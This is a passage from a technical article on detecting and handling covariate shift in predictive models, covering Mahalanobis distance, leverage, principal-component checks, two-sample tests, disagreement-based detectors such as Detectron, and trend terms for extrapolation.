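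This distance treats all directions alike. The Mahalanobis distance divides each score by the training standard deviation along its component. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write its square as a sum over components. With $s_i$ again the sum of squares of the training inputs along component $i$, this is

$$M^2 = \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{s_i/n}.$$

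For least squares with a constant term, the leverage of the same input is

$$\frac{1}{n} + \sum_i \frac{z_i^2}{s_i} = \frac{1 + M^2}{n}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance therefore gives the prediction variance of a linear model directly, once we know the noise variance.

Reconstruction error measures what the plot leaves out. To calculate it, we keep an input's scores on the first few components, set the rest to zero, convert back to the original variables, and measure the distance between the result and the actual input. *Measuring covariate shift*, a Poisot Lab guide to software for modelling where species live, calculates this error for every cell of a map to show where the climate differs most from the training data.

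The table compares these measures for three months in the temperature and vapour example, with 100 normally distributed training inputs. The reconstruction keeps only the first component.

| Month (temperature, vapour) | Distance | Percentile | $M^2$ | Leverage | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and moist (1.5, 1.5) | 2.1 | 88 | 2.5 | 0.035 | 0 |
| Warm and dry (1.5, −1.5) | 2.1 | 88 | 22.5 | 0.235 | 2.1 |
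| Very warm and moist (5, 5) | 7.1 | 100 | 27.8 | 0.288 | 0 |

Plain distance does not distinguish the warm, dry month from the warm, moist one, although the dry month's leverage is nearly seven times as high. Reconstruction error is high for the dry month but not for the very warm one, which lies far out along the component we kept, whereas leverage is high for both.

Lecture notes from Dalhousie University classify a new input as an extrapolation if its leverage is higher than that of every training input. In the five-point example, the highest training leverage is 0.6, and an input of 3 has a leverage of 1.1. The rule can miss gaps in the data. If the training inputs form two clusters, a point halfway between them has low leverage but no data around it. A well-specified linear model does have low prediction variance there, but a more flexible model may have little data to constrain its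 predictions.

Leverage also requires inverting $X^\top X$. The documentation of tidymodels, a collection of modelling packages for the R language, warns that this works poorly when inputs are extremely correlated, and not at all when one input is an exact linear combination of others. The principal-component distance in tidymodels avoids the inversion, but adding up many components can dilute a shift along one of them. In the documentation's example, newly built houses in Ames, Iowa, stood out on the first component, which depends most on the year of construction, but their distances across 44 components were only at the 5th and 45th percentiles.

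Reconstruction error is useful for the features inside a neural network, which often number in the hundreds. Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, used it to check images for a network that detects melanoma. They trained the network on a collection that consists mostly of images of light skin, and fitted 64 components to its features for 1,500 training images. They then scored each new image by

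$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{(\text{reconstruction error})^2}{(\text{distance from the training centre})^2}$$

and flagged it if its score was lower than 95% of the scores in a validation set from the same collection. This flagged 7% of a separate test set from that collection, and 37 of 100 images of darker skin from another archive.

The network classified 84.8% of the test images from the original collection correctly, but only 64% of the 100 images of darker skin. It was right on 81% of the 63 darker-skin images that passed the check, and on only about 13 of the 37 that were flagged, which is worse than expected from guessing. The numbers are small, but most of the drop in accuracy came from the flagged images. As in the table, however, the check misses images far out along the 64 components, because their $R^2$ is close to 1.

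### Chicago trains in 2020

*When Should You Trust Your Predictions?*, a chapter of Max Kuhn and Julia Silge's book on modelling in R, gives an example with a much larger error. The task is to predict how many people enter Clark and Lake, a train station in downtown Chicago, each day. The inputs are calendar features, such as day of the week and year, and the number of riders at 20 stations 14 days earlier. The data cover 5,698 days up to August 2016, according to tidymodels' *Case Study on Transportation* (2023). Kuhn and Silge fitted a linear model to all but the last 14 days, tested it on those, and applied it to two weeks in June 2020.

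| Day | Riders (thousands) | Prediction | 95% interval | Distance percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 15 August 2016 | 20.6 | 20.3 | 16.2 to 24.5 | 66.7 |
| Saturday 20 August 2016 | 6.2 | 7.5 | 3.3 to 11.7 | 55.2 |
| Monday 1 June 2020 | 0.002 | 20.1 | 15.9 to 24.3 | 99.8 |
| Friday 5 June 2020 | 1.95 | 20.7 | 16.6 to 24.9 | 99.7 |
| Saturday 6 June 2020 | 1.08 | 9.0 | 4.9 to 13.2 | 100 |

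The root-mean-square error was 865 riders in August 2016 and 17,200 in June 2020. The intervals were between 8,300 and 8,400 riders wide in both years.

To calculate the percentiles, Kuhn and Silge found the principal components of the 20 station counts in the training data and kept the first nine, which account for 99% of the variance. Half of the training days are within 3.7 units of the centre. The first six days of June 2020 are between 9.3 and 10.1 units away, at or above the 99.7th percentile. Anyone using this check would have known to distrust the predictions before seeing the real counts.

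However, prediction variance explains almost none of the 2020 error. A 95% interval for a new outcome extends about $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{1+h}$ on each side of the prediction, where $h$ is the leverage. The 2016 intervals imply that $\sigma$ is about 2.1 thousand, so the error of 0.865 thousand came from two weeks that were unusually easy to predict. The intervals hardly widen in 2020, so $h$ must still be below 0.1 and the standard deviation of the predictions below 700 riders. For prediction variance to explain an error of 17.2 thousand, the leverage would have to be about 65 and the intervals eight times as wide. With more than 5,000 training days, a linear model estimates its coefficients precisely enough that even an extreme input has low leverage.

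That leaves bias and conditional shift. The inputs had certainly shifted, because the counts from 14 days earlier came from the second half of May, well into the pandemic. But the relation between those counts and later ridership had probably changed too. Between 2001 and 2016, a very low count on a Monday usually had a temporary cause, such as a public holiday or a snowstorm, and ridership had recovered two weeks later. A prediction of 20,000 may therefore have been about right under the old relation. In 2020, counts were that low because people were staying at home, which they were still doing two weeks later.

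A closure also caused part of the error. Transit officials had suspended service after protests at the end of May. Fox 32 Chicago's *CTA service resumes, but remains suspended downtown* reported that no trains or buses ran on Monday 1 June in the Loop, the downtown district that includes the station. CBS News' *CTA Service Resumes Tuesday; No Service In, Near Downtown* (2020) described a similar suspension on 2 June. The closure explains why only two people entered the station on Monday, and none of the model's inputs record closures. But by Friday the count had recovered to only 1,950, and the prediction was still almost 19,000 too high, so most of the error had another cause.

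Adding an input for the share of people staying at home might turn much of this into covariate shift. It would not have helped the model, though, because that share had barely changed before 2016, so the training data would have contained almost no information about its effect.

The check worked in June because the pandemic had changed the inputs as well as the outcome. It would have failed in March 2020, when ridership first collapsed, because the lagged counts still came from normal days for two weeks. During that time, the distances would have looked ordinary even though the predictions were already far too high.

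### Why the first components can miss a harmful shift

Prediction variance grows fastest along the directions in which the training inputs vary least, and a plot of the first principal components leaves these directions out. In the two-input example, only the second input shifts, and it varies little in the training data, so the first component shows no change.

Standardizing would make that shift visible, because it gives both inputs a training variance of 1. But it doesn't help when the training inputs vary little in some direction because they are correlated. If temperature and vapour become uncorrelated in the test data, the average prediction variance nearly triples, yet the inputs' variance along the first component falls from 1.8 to 1. A plot of that component alone would make the test inputs look less extreme than the training inputs.

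Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, compares how much different shifts change the distribution of scores along each component. For two correlated, normally distributed inputs, he proves that the second, lower-variance component changes more if only one input's mean changes, only one input's variance rises, or the correlation weakens. For example, if only temperature rises, by one standard deviation, the test cloud moves by 0.5 training standard deviations along the first component and by 1.6 along the second.

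One exception is when two positively correlated inputs rise by the same number of standard deviations, because the whole displacement is then along the first component. In the temperature and vapour example, the first component is the more sensitive one whenever both inputs rise and neither rises by more than twice as many standard deviations as the other. A plot of the first components is therefore well suited to showing a shift such as global warming, in which temperature and vapour rise together, but less suited to showing a change in how they vary relative to each other.

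Tveten also simulated shifts with 20 and 100 inputs. On average, the components with the least variance were again the most sensitive, though the results varied a lot with the correlations and the shift.

The same pattern appears in neural networks. Kamoi and Kobayashi took a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of objects and animals, and tested whether its 512 features could be used to detect images of house numbers. They measured detection by the chance that a house number gets a higher Mahalanobis distance than a familiar image. This chance was 88.1% with the first nine principal components and 94.1% with the other 503, which was slightly better than with all 512. But a classifier using only the first nine components was as accurate as one using all of them (94.1%), while one using only the other 503 was right 20.5% of the time.

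Directions in which the training inputs vary little can be very useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs but nearly useless for prediction. A shift along these directions is harmful if the model has fitted noisy coefficients there, as least squares does, but may be harmless if the model ignores them.

In the Chicago data, the first component mostly separates weekdays from weekends. *Many:Many Transformations*, a textbook chapter that uses the same ridership data with more stations, says this difference completely drives the results. For weekends alone, the first component accounts for 60.4% of the variance and the second for 5%, and it takes 36 components to reach 95%. A plot of the first two components would therefore leave out about a third of the weekend variance.

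Splitting the data by type of day also makes a shift easier to detect. *Sensitivity of principal components to system changes in the presence of non-stationarity* (2022) studied systems that switch between several normal states, as a railway does between weekdays and weekends. Accounting for the states made changes easier to detect, and the gain was largest for the components with the least variance. A weekday with as few riders as a typical Sunday may look ordinary in the combined data but would stand out among weekdays.

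The textbook chapter recommends plotting all components on the same scale to avoid overinterpreting small patterns in the low-variance ones, which is good advice for exploring a single dataset. For detecting a shift, it is better to divide each score by its training standard deviation and to plot the last few components as well as the first. If a component has a training standard deviation of 0.1, a score of 1 is 10 standard deviations from the centre but would be invisible on a common scale.

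### When the clouds differ without a shift

If there are few training examples and many input variables, the training and test points can look different even when both come from the same distribution. The first component is the direction in which this particular training set varies most, so it partly reflects noise in the training inputs. The test inputs have different noise, so they vary less along that direction.

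Lee, Zou and Wright (2010), in *Convergence and prediction of principal component scores in high-dimensional settings*, calculate the size of this effect when most directions contain only noise. Let $r$ be the true variance along a component divided by the variance of the noise in each direction. In large samples with $p$ inputs, the typical score of a new input is smaller than that of a training input by the factor

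$$\frac{r - 1}{r - 1 + p/n},$$

provided $r$ is larger than $1 + \sqrt{p/n}$. With 100 examples, 100 inputs and $r = 5$, the factor is 0.8. In a simulation with 100 examples from three groups and 5,000 inputs, Lee and colleagues estimated factors of 0.47 and 0.33 for the first two components. The test cloud was thus less than half as wide as the training cloud, although nothing had shifted. The Chicago model has 20 station counts and 5,684 training days, so the effect there is negligible.

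Along thin directions, the training sample instead understates the variance, so new inputs look too spread out. With 100 examples and 50 input variables, as in the earlier least-squares calculation, leverage is on average about twice as high for new inputs as for training inputs, which could be mistaken for a shift.

Shrinkage of the test scores can also ruin predictions. In *A Cure for Variance Inflation in High Dimensional Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Abrahamsen and Hansen (2011) simulated two curved clusters of points with 500 training examples and 1,000 inputs. They trained a classifier on the scores from kernel principal component analysis, a nonlinear version of the method. It misclassified 0.2% of the training examples but 40% of the test examples, because the test scores had shrunk towards zero and many had crossed the boundary between the classes.

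As a remedy, they leave out each training example in turn, fit the components to the rest, and project the omitted example. The resulting scores show how widely new inputs from the same distribution should spread. They then rescale the test scores to match the training scores. In the simulation, a version of this rescaling reduced the test error from 40% to 0.2%.

Only the first half of this remedy is safe for detecting a shift. Abrahamsen and Hansen replace the sorted test scores with the sorted training scores, which forces the two distributions to match and would hide any real shift in the test inputs.

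We can split the training data in two, fit the components on one part, and project both the other part and the test inputs. The held-out inputs didn't influence the components, so they spread less along the wide directions and more along the thin ones than the fitted inputs do, just as unshifted test inputs would. If the test cloud still looks different from the held-out cloud, the cause is either a shift or chance, and a formal test on the scores can help to rule out the latter. Distance percentiles should also be computed from held-out inputs, as they were for Attia and Mukherjee's threshold.

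With daily or monthly data, holding out whole years is better than holding out randomly chosen days. A random day resembles the days around it, which are still used to fit the components, so it would look more like the fitting data than a new day would. A held-out year also shows how much the inputs normally change from one year to the next.

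## How can a harmful shift be told from a harmless one before labels arrive?

If the test inputs look different from held-out training inputs in a principal-component plot, a two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce such a difference. It doesn't require labels for the test inputs. But a real difference in the inputs may not make the predictions worse, so we also have to look at the model.

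### Tests on the inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the distributions of one input at a time. Let $F_{\text{train}}(z)$ be the share of training values that are at most $z$, and $F_{\text{test}}(z)$ the same share for the test values. The test statistic is the largest gap between them,

$$Z = \max_z \big|F_{\text{train}}(z) - F_{\text{test}}(z)\big|.$$

With $n$ training and $m$ test inputs from the same distribution, $Z$ exceeds $1.36\sqrt{(n+m)/nm}$ about 5% of the time. Testing $K$ input variables gives $K$ chances of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to $5\%/K$.

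Testing each input separately can miss a change in how inputs vary together. In the temperature and vapour example, the two inputs became uncorrelated while each kept its mean and variance, so separate KS tests would not detect the change. KS tests on the principal-component scores work better. The gap is 0.07 along the first component and 0.19 along the second. The second gap exceeds the corrected threshold with 200 inputs in each set (0.15) but not with 100 (0.21). Comparing variances would be far more sensitive here, because the variance along the second component is five times higher in the test data, and a ratio of about 1.6 would be significant with 100 inputs in each set.

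Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the inputs at once. It uses a kernel, a measure of similarity such as $\kappa(x,x') = \exp(-\lVert x-x'\rVert^2/\tau)$, where $\tau$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. For training inputs $x_i$ and test inputs $x'_j$, the usual estimate is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x_i,x_j)}{n(n-1)} + \frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\kappa(x'_i,x'_j)}{m(m-1)} - \frac{2\sum_{i,j}\kappa(x_i,x'_j)}{nm}.$$

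The squared maximum mean discrepancy measures how much the new inputs differ from the training inputs. It adds the average similarity within each set, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the sets. If the distributions are the same, it averages zero. To find out how large it can get by chance, we shuffle the inputs between the two sets many times and recalculate it each time.

Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from test inputs. We train it on half of each set and measure its accuracy on the other half. If the distributions are the same, it will do no better than chance on average. With 100 held-out inputs, half from each set, 59 correct classifications would be significant at the 5% level. The classifier can also supply importance weights.

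### A benchmark on images

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They added noise, rotated and zoomed images, removed examples of one class, and altered images to fool a classifier. They ran each test on samples of 10 to 10,000 test images and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

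They applied the tests to the raw pixels and to several shorter descriptions of each image, including 32 principal components and the class probabilities from a network already trained to label the images. The table shows the share of shifts detected at the 5% level.

| Test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| KS, principal components | 11% | 36% | 54% | 63% |
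| KS, class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD, principal components | 15% | 38% | 55% | – |
| MMD, class probabilities | 16% | 35% | 50% | – |
| Domain classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Principal components gave almost no improvement over raw pixels, and with 10,000 images they did worse. This may be because the first 32 components leave out the low-variance directions, where many shifts are easiest to see. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) instead proposes simulating plausible changes and monitoring the components that respond most.

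Class probabilities worked best with KS tests, but they had no such advantage with MMD. They are convenient because anyone who has deployed a classifier already has them. However, different inputs can produce the same probabilities, so some shifts don't change them.

The averages also don't show how much detection depends on the size of the shift. With KS tests on class probabilities, Rabanser and colleagues detected 54% of large shifts from 20 images, but needed 10,000 to detect the same share of small ones.

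Newer comparisons also find no single best test. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) reports that larger batches generally help, but that a detector can behave differently with a different network or shift. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) repeated some of the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues with KS tests and MMD, and found that images altered to fool a classifier were the hardest single type of shift to detect when they made up a small part of the test set.

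### Why a significant shift may be harmless

Rabanser and colleagues found two shifts that did no harm. In one, they trained a network on photographs of 100 objects taken from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from the opposite side. Their shift-detection tests picked up the change, but the network was just as accurate. The other was in MNIST, whose training and test sets are supposed to come from the same distribution. The training sixes lean slightly more to the right than the test sixes, and a KS test gave a p-value of $2.7\times10^{-10}$.

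With enough data, even a trivial shift becomes statistically significant. Suppose we fit a well-specified straight line to 100,000 training inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the mean of 100,000 test inputs is 0.05. The KS gap is 0.020, more than three times the threshold of 0.006. Yet the average prediction variance rises by only about 0.1%.

A harmful shift can also be hard to detect. In the two-input example, suppose the training variances are 1 and 0.01 and each set has 100 inputs. If the standard deviation of the second input rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the average prediction variance of least squares rises from 0.02 to 0.10. But the second input still varies much less than the first, so the shift has little effect on the distances between inputs. With $\tau$ set to the median of those distances, as Rabanser and colleagues did, the expected $\text{MMD}^2$ on the unscaled inputs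 is about 0.006. The observed value would have to exceed roughly 0.015 to be significant, so the test would usually miss the shift. Standardizing the inputs first would make the shift much easier to detect.

For a linear model, the average leverage of the test inputs is a better guide to prediction variance than either statistical test, because a large sample does not inflate it.

Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, proposes comparing how much each input contributes to the predictions. In a linear model, this contribution is the coefficient times the input's distance from its mean. A shift in an input that the model doesn't use therefore raises no alarm.

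*USAD* (2026), a paper on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, suggests allowing for some harmless shift by raising an alarm only if the difference between inputs exceeds an acceptable range. Its example of an acceptable shift is CIFAR-10.1, a new set of test photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. But in a comparison described below, a model was 12.4 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10.1, and the researchers classed the shift as harmful. The size of the difference between inputs does not determine how much harm has occurred or how much is acceptable.

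### Disagreement between models that fit the training data

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, instead test how firmly the training data determine the predictions on new inputs. Their method, Detectron, looks for classifiers that fit the training data as well as the original one but give different answers on the new inputs:

1. Take a small batch of $N$ new inputs and record the original classifier's predictions.
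2. Train another classifier of the same type to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the recorded predictions. Each new input gets a weight of $1/(N+1)$, so disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.
3. Set aside the inputs on which it disagrees, and train another classifier to disagree on the rest. Train up to five in this way.
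4. Calculate the share of the batch on which at least one classifier disagreed.
5. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of unseen inputs from the training distribution. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is higher than 95% of these.

A variant of the last two steps compares how uncertain the classifiers' averaged predictions are, measured by their entropy.

There is an exact counterpart for least squares. Suppose we move the coefficients away from $\hat\beta$ by a vector $d$. The sum of squared training errors rises by $d^\top X^\top X d$, and the prediction at $x_0$ changes by $x_0^\top d$. If we allow the sum to rise by at most $\delta$, the largest possible change in the prediction is

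$$\sqrt{\delta\, x_0^\top (X^\top X)^{-1}x_0},$$

which is the square root of $\delta$ times the leverage. For a straight line fitted to 100 examples, with $\delta = 1$, the prediction can move by 0.1 at $x_0 = 0$ and by 1.0 at $x_0 = 10$. Models that fit the training data can therefore disagree most where the prediction variance is high.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts that lower accuracy: CIFAR-10.1, images of lymph-node tissue from different hospitals (Camelyon17), and heart-disease records from different hospitals. For each dataset and batch size, they drew 100 test batches. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

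| Method | CIFAR-10.1: 10 inputs | 50 inputs | Camelyon17: 10 | 50 | Heart disease: 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS, class probabilities | 7% | 12% | 16% | 87% | 13% | 46% |
| MMD, learned kernel | 24% | 5% | 42% | 69% | 9% | 27% |
| Domain classifier | 3% | 4% | 11% | 59% | 15% | 98% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37% | 83% | 97% | 96% | 24% | 82% |
| Detectron, entropy | 35% | 92% | 97% | 100% | 45% | 100% |

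On Camelyon17 and the heart-disease data, Detectron's lead over the other methods is much larger with 10 inputs than with 50, but on CIFAR-10.1 it grows with batch size. On the heart-disease data, the domain classifier matched Detectron at about 40 patients. Detectron used decision trees on that data while some of the other methods used a neural network, so the comparison is partly between different types of model.

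All three shifts are harmful, so these results don't show whether Detectron also flags harmless ones. The theorem behind it proves that enough extra disagreement on unseen inputs implies a covariate shift, but not that the shift is harmful. Like the bootstrap, disagreement doesn't reveal bias shared by the whole model family, such as the bias of straight lines fitted to the bent curve. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge that Detectron may miss harmful shifts if the model family is too simple. Detectron applies only to classification and needs the training data each time it checks a new batch.

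In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) remove the need for the training data. During training, their method, D3M, learns a distribution over the outputs of the network's last layer. It then draws alternative predictions from that distribution and measures how often they disagree with the original ones. With 50 inputs, it detected 74% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, 99% of Camelyon17 batches and 69% of heart-disease batches, the last with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. These figures allow up to 10% false alarms, which slightly favours D3M in a comparison with Detectron.

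D3M was also tested on models that predict from hospital records which patients will die within 14 days. A model trained on records from before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. When a model was trained on adults aged 18 to 52 and the test data also included patients of other ages, performance fell clearly, and D3M and all the methods compared with it detected the shift.

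### How often do harmless shifts cause alarms?

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 existing detectors and a new one on 14 shifts, using batches of 128 inputs. Shifts that lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points counted as harmful, which gave seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

The models were TabPFN and TabICL, two networks that take a labelled training set and new inputs together and make predictions without retraining. The new detector, CALD, briefly retrains the last part of the network to answer correctly on a small labelled set from the training distribution and to disagree with the network's earlier predictions on the new batch. When the new inputs resemble the training data, these aims conflict and the error on the labelled set stays fairly high, so an unusually low error signals a shift.

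Averaging their detection rates over each group of seven gives the following alarm rates.

| Detector | Harmful shifts | Harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD, learned kernel | 94% | 83% |
| Class probabilities, two-sample test | 88% | 53% |
| Highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD on TabICL | 95% | 43% |

MMD's high detection rate is not very informative, because it raises an alarm for almost everything. In one census dataset, accuracy was 9.4 points higher after the shift, and MMD still raised an alarm every time. CALD on TabICL had fewer false alarms than a simple check of the network's confidence, but still raised them for 43% of harmless batches. CALD's settings also came partly from known shifted data, which a user would not normally have.

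Nguyen and colleagues explain why some false alarms are unavoidable. A shift changes accuracy only if it changes the share of inputs that fall where the model makes mistakes, but a detector based on the network's features also responds to shifts that leave this share unchanged.

A more direct approach is to estimate the accuracy on the new inputs. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) uses labelled held-out data to learn how the probability of a correct answer depends on signals such as the classifier's confidence, then applies this relation to the new inputs. The filter approves the model only if there is enough evidence that its accuracy on these inputs is no more than a chosen margin below its accuracy on labelled test data. On a satellite-image task, the filter detected every accuracy drop of more than 3 percentage points.

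This works only if a given level of confidence means the same thing on the new inputs. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about the shift. It is more plausible if the new inputs are a subgroup of the training distribution. If a classifier becomes more confident as inputs move further from its training data, the estimate would be reassuring when it should not be.

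### Subtle shifts remain hard to detect

In *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling*, Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors that score images one at a time. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a shifted image gets a higher score than an unshifted one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

The unshifted images came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Established detectors that had seen no shifted images scored about 54% to 59% on ImageNet-V2, a new test set very similar to the original. The best of them scored 85% to 87% on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the same kinds of objects. A detector trained on images marked as shifted or unshifted reached 90.6% on ImageNet-V2, so its images do differ detectably from the originals.

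These scores are for single images, and weak evidence adds up over a batch. If a detector has an AUROC of 58%, a rank test comparing 100 new images with 100 old ones would detect the shift about 60% of the time. With 500 of each, it would almost always detect it. Low scores are therefore a bigger problem for someone deciding whether to trust one prediction than for someone monitoring thousands.

Unlabelled images from the new distribution also help. Gabetni and colleagues developed a method that learns from images known to be unshifted and a mixture of shifted and unshifted images that aren't marked as either. With features from a standard image network, it reached 84.6% on ImageNet-V2, compared with 88.1% for a classifier trained on examples that were all marked as shifted or unshifted.

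### What a few labels add

None of these methods can detect a conditional shift that leaves the input distribution $p(x)$ unchanged. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) argues that the distribution of any quantity calculated from the inputs then stays the same too, including the model's predictions, its confidence and its disagreement with other models.

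For example, suppose the true relation changes from $1 + 2x$ to $1 + x$ while the inputs keep a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The expected squared error of a line fitted to 100 old examples would rise from 1.02 to 2.02, but a test on the inputs would raise an alarm no more often than if nothing had changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that fraudsters can exploit this by changing their methods while keeping the distribution of inputs the same.

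Old labels can help if the relation between inputs and labels has not changed. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) reproduce an observed shift on labelled data and measure the model's performance there. This requires knowing whether the population changed or the data pipeline introduced errors, because both can produce the same change in the recorded inputs. A rise in recorded temperatures could come from warmer weather or a faulty sensor, and the predictions should rise only if the weather is warmer.

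New labels provide evidence about the relation between inputs and labels. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that a domain classifier most confidently assigns to the test set, then checking the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, a good approximation of the test accuracy required 100 to 1,000 times fewer labels than the total number of images.

Suppose a classifier is normally right 95% of the time, and we label the 20 most unusual inputs. If it gets only 15 right, that is strong evidence of harm, because five or more mistakes would normally occur only about 0.3% of the time. But the drop in accuracy on the most unusual inputs can be larger than the overall drop. If these inputs make up a tenth of the test set, and accuracy is 75% on them and 95% elsewhere, overall accuracy is still 93%.

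Labelling only unusual inputs also misses any change in the relation between inputs and labels among ordinary ones. Labelling a random sample covers that case but takes more labels. With 200 random labels, a test at the 5% level would detect a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% about 85% of the time.

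## When does an explicit trend term help?

Detecting a shift doesn't improve the predictions. If the inputs will keep drifting, we can build an assumption about how the output continues into the model. The usual way is to add a simple function, the trend term, to a flexible model of whatever the trend leaves over:

$$\hat f(x) = \hat m(x) + \hat g(x).$$

Here $\hat m$ is often a straight line in time or in another drifting input, and $\hat g$ is a tree, forest, Gaussian process or neural network fitted to the residuals $y_i - \hat m(x_i)$. Within the training data, $\hat g$ corrects the trend's errors. Far outside them, a Gaussian process returns to zero and a tree stays at its last value, so the trend determines how the prediction changes.

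On the curve $f(x) = x + 0.1x^2$, the true value at $x_0 = 10$ is 20, and a tree alone has a squared bias of 321 there. Fitting a straight line and then a tree to the line's residuals reduces the squared bias to 94, with an average prediction of 10.3. The tree contributes only 0.2 of that prediction because it can fit the bend within the training data but cannot extrapolate it.

### One dataset, two continuations

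Suppose $y = 2t$ plus noise of variance 1, with 100 training points spread evenly over $t = 0$ to $10$, and we want a prediction at $t = 15$. The true value there is 30. A tree whose outermost leaf holds the five latest points predicts about 19.6, so it misses by about 10. A least-squares line has no bias, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{100} + \frac{(15-5)^2}{850}} \approx 0.36.$$

Now suppose the true function rises to 20 at $t = 10$ and then stays there. The training data have the same distribution as before, so the predictions do not change, but the true value at $t = 15$ is now 20.

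| True function after $t = 10$ | Tree: squared bias | Tree: variance | Line: squared bias | Line: variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising | 108 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Stays at 20 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 100 | 0.13 |

Both cases are pure covariate shift, because the same function relates $t$ to $y$ throughout. If that function flattens, the line is misspecified only where there are no training data. A bootstrap would give the line a standard error of about 0.36 in both cases.

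Outside the training data, a trend term replaces the flexible model's default behaviour with an assumption that we cannot check against those data. It lowers the error only if that assumption still holds there. A tree's default also assumes something, that the output stops changing exactly where the data end.

If the true function were constant, estimating a slope would add only 0.12 to the variance at $t = 15$, so the choice between the line and the tree depends mostly on which bias is more likely. More complicated trends add more variance. A quadratic, for example, would have a standard error of about 1.3.

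### Removing the trend before fitting

Martínez and Frías (2026), in *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, measured how much a trend assumption helps on 23,000 yearly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Their trees predict each value from the previous five, and each forecast becomes an input for the next. An ordinary tree can't forecast a value outside a series' historical range, but about 76% of the series left that range in the next six years.

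Three remedies were tried. Differencing predicts the change from one year to the next. An additive transformation subtracts the mean of the five inputs from each input and the output, then adds it back to the forecast. A multiplicative version divides by that mean instead, which suits exponential growth.

If a series rises by 2 a year, each value is 6 above the mean of the previous five. With the additive transformation, the tree only has to predict a constant 6, and its forecasts keep rising. The transformation also removes the drift from the inputs, much as using relative humidity did in the climate simulation by Beucler and colleagues.

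| Method | Mean error | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, no transformation | 7.90 | 6.58 |
| Tree, additive | 3.39 | 2.47 |
| Tree, differencing | 4.02 | 2.67 |
| Tree, multiplicative | 4.56 | 3.30 |
| Random forest, additive | 3.17 | 2.28 |
| Exponential smoothing | 3.44 | 2.33 |

Errors are scaled so that 1 is the average error, over the series' history, of predicting no change from one year to the next. The additive transformation cut the mean error of a single tree by more than half, to slightly below that of exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. A forest of 500 trees reduced the mean error by only another 6%, but its median error was also lower than that of exponential smoothing, while the single tree's was not. The multiplicative version did worse, and its forecasts rose too fast in an example with a linear trend.

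It is hard to tell from a single series whether trends persist, but 23,000 series provide a lot of evidence. Some of these trends presumably flattened or reversed, yet continuing them was still much better on average than stopping them at the edge of the data. This result is for six-year forecasts of yearly series, so it may not apply to longer horizons or other kinds of data.

### A Gaussian process with a linear mean

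Universal kriging, a method from geostatistics, replaces the constant mean of a plain Gaussian process with a trend whose coefficients it estimates together with the rest of the model. For a linear trend, let $h_0 = (1, x_0)^\top$, let $H$ hold the corresponding rows for the training inputs, and write $C = K + \sigma^2 I$. The estimated coefficients and the prediction, given in *Some Theory for the Analysis of Random Fields* for the case without noise, are

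$$\hat\beta = (H^\top C^{-1}H)^{-1}H^\top C^{-1}y, \qquad \mu(x_0) = h_0^\top\hat\beta + k_0^\top C^{-1}(y - H\hat\beta).$$

The reported variance gains a term for the uncertainty in the coefficients:

$$v(x_0) = v_0 - k_0^\top C^{-1}k_0 + r^\top(H^\top C^{-1}H)^{-1}r, \qquad r = h_0 - H^\top C^{-1}k_0.$$

Far from the data, $k_0$ goes to zero, so the prediction becomes the trend $h_0^\top\hat\beta$. The extra term grows with the square of the distance. If we remove the Gaussian process by setting $v_0 = 0$, the extra term equals the noise variance times the leverage.

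The five-point example has inputs from $-2$ to $2$ and $f(x) = 1 + 2x$, and we again set $v_0 = 9$ and $\ell = 1$. At $x_0 = 6$ the true value is 13.

| Model | Average prediction | Prediction variance | Reported variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, constant mean of 1 | 1 | 0.0 | 9 |
| Gaussian process, estimated linear mean | 13 | 5.0 | 58 |
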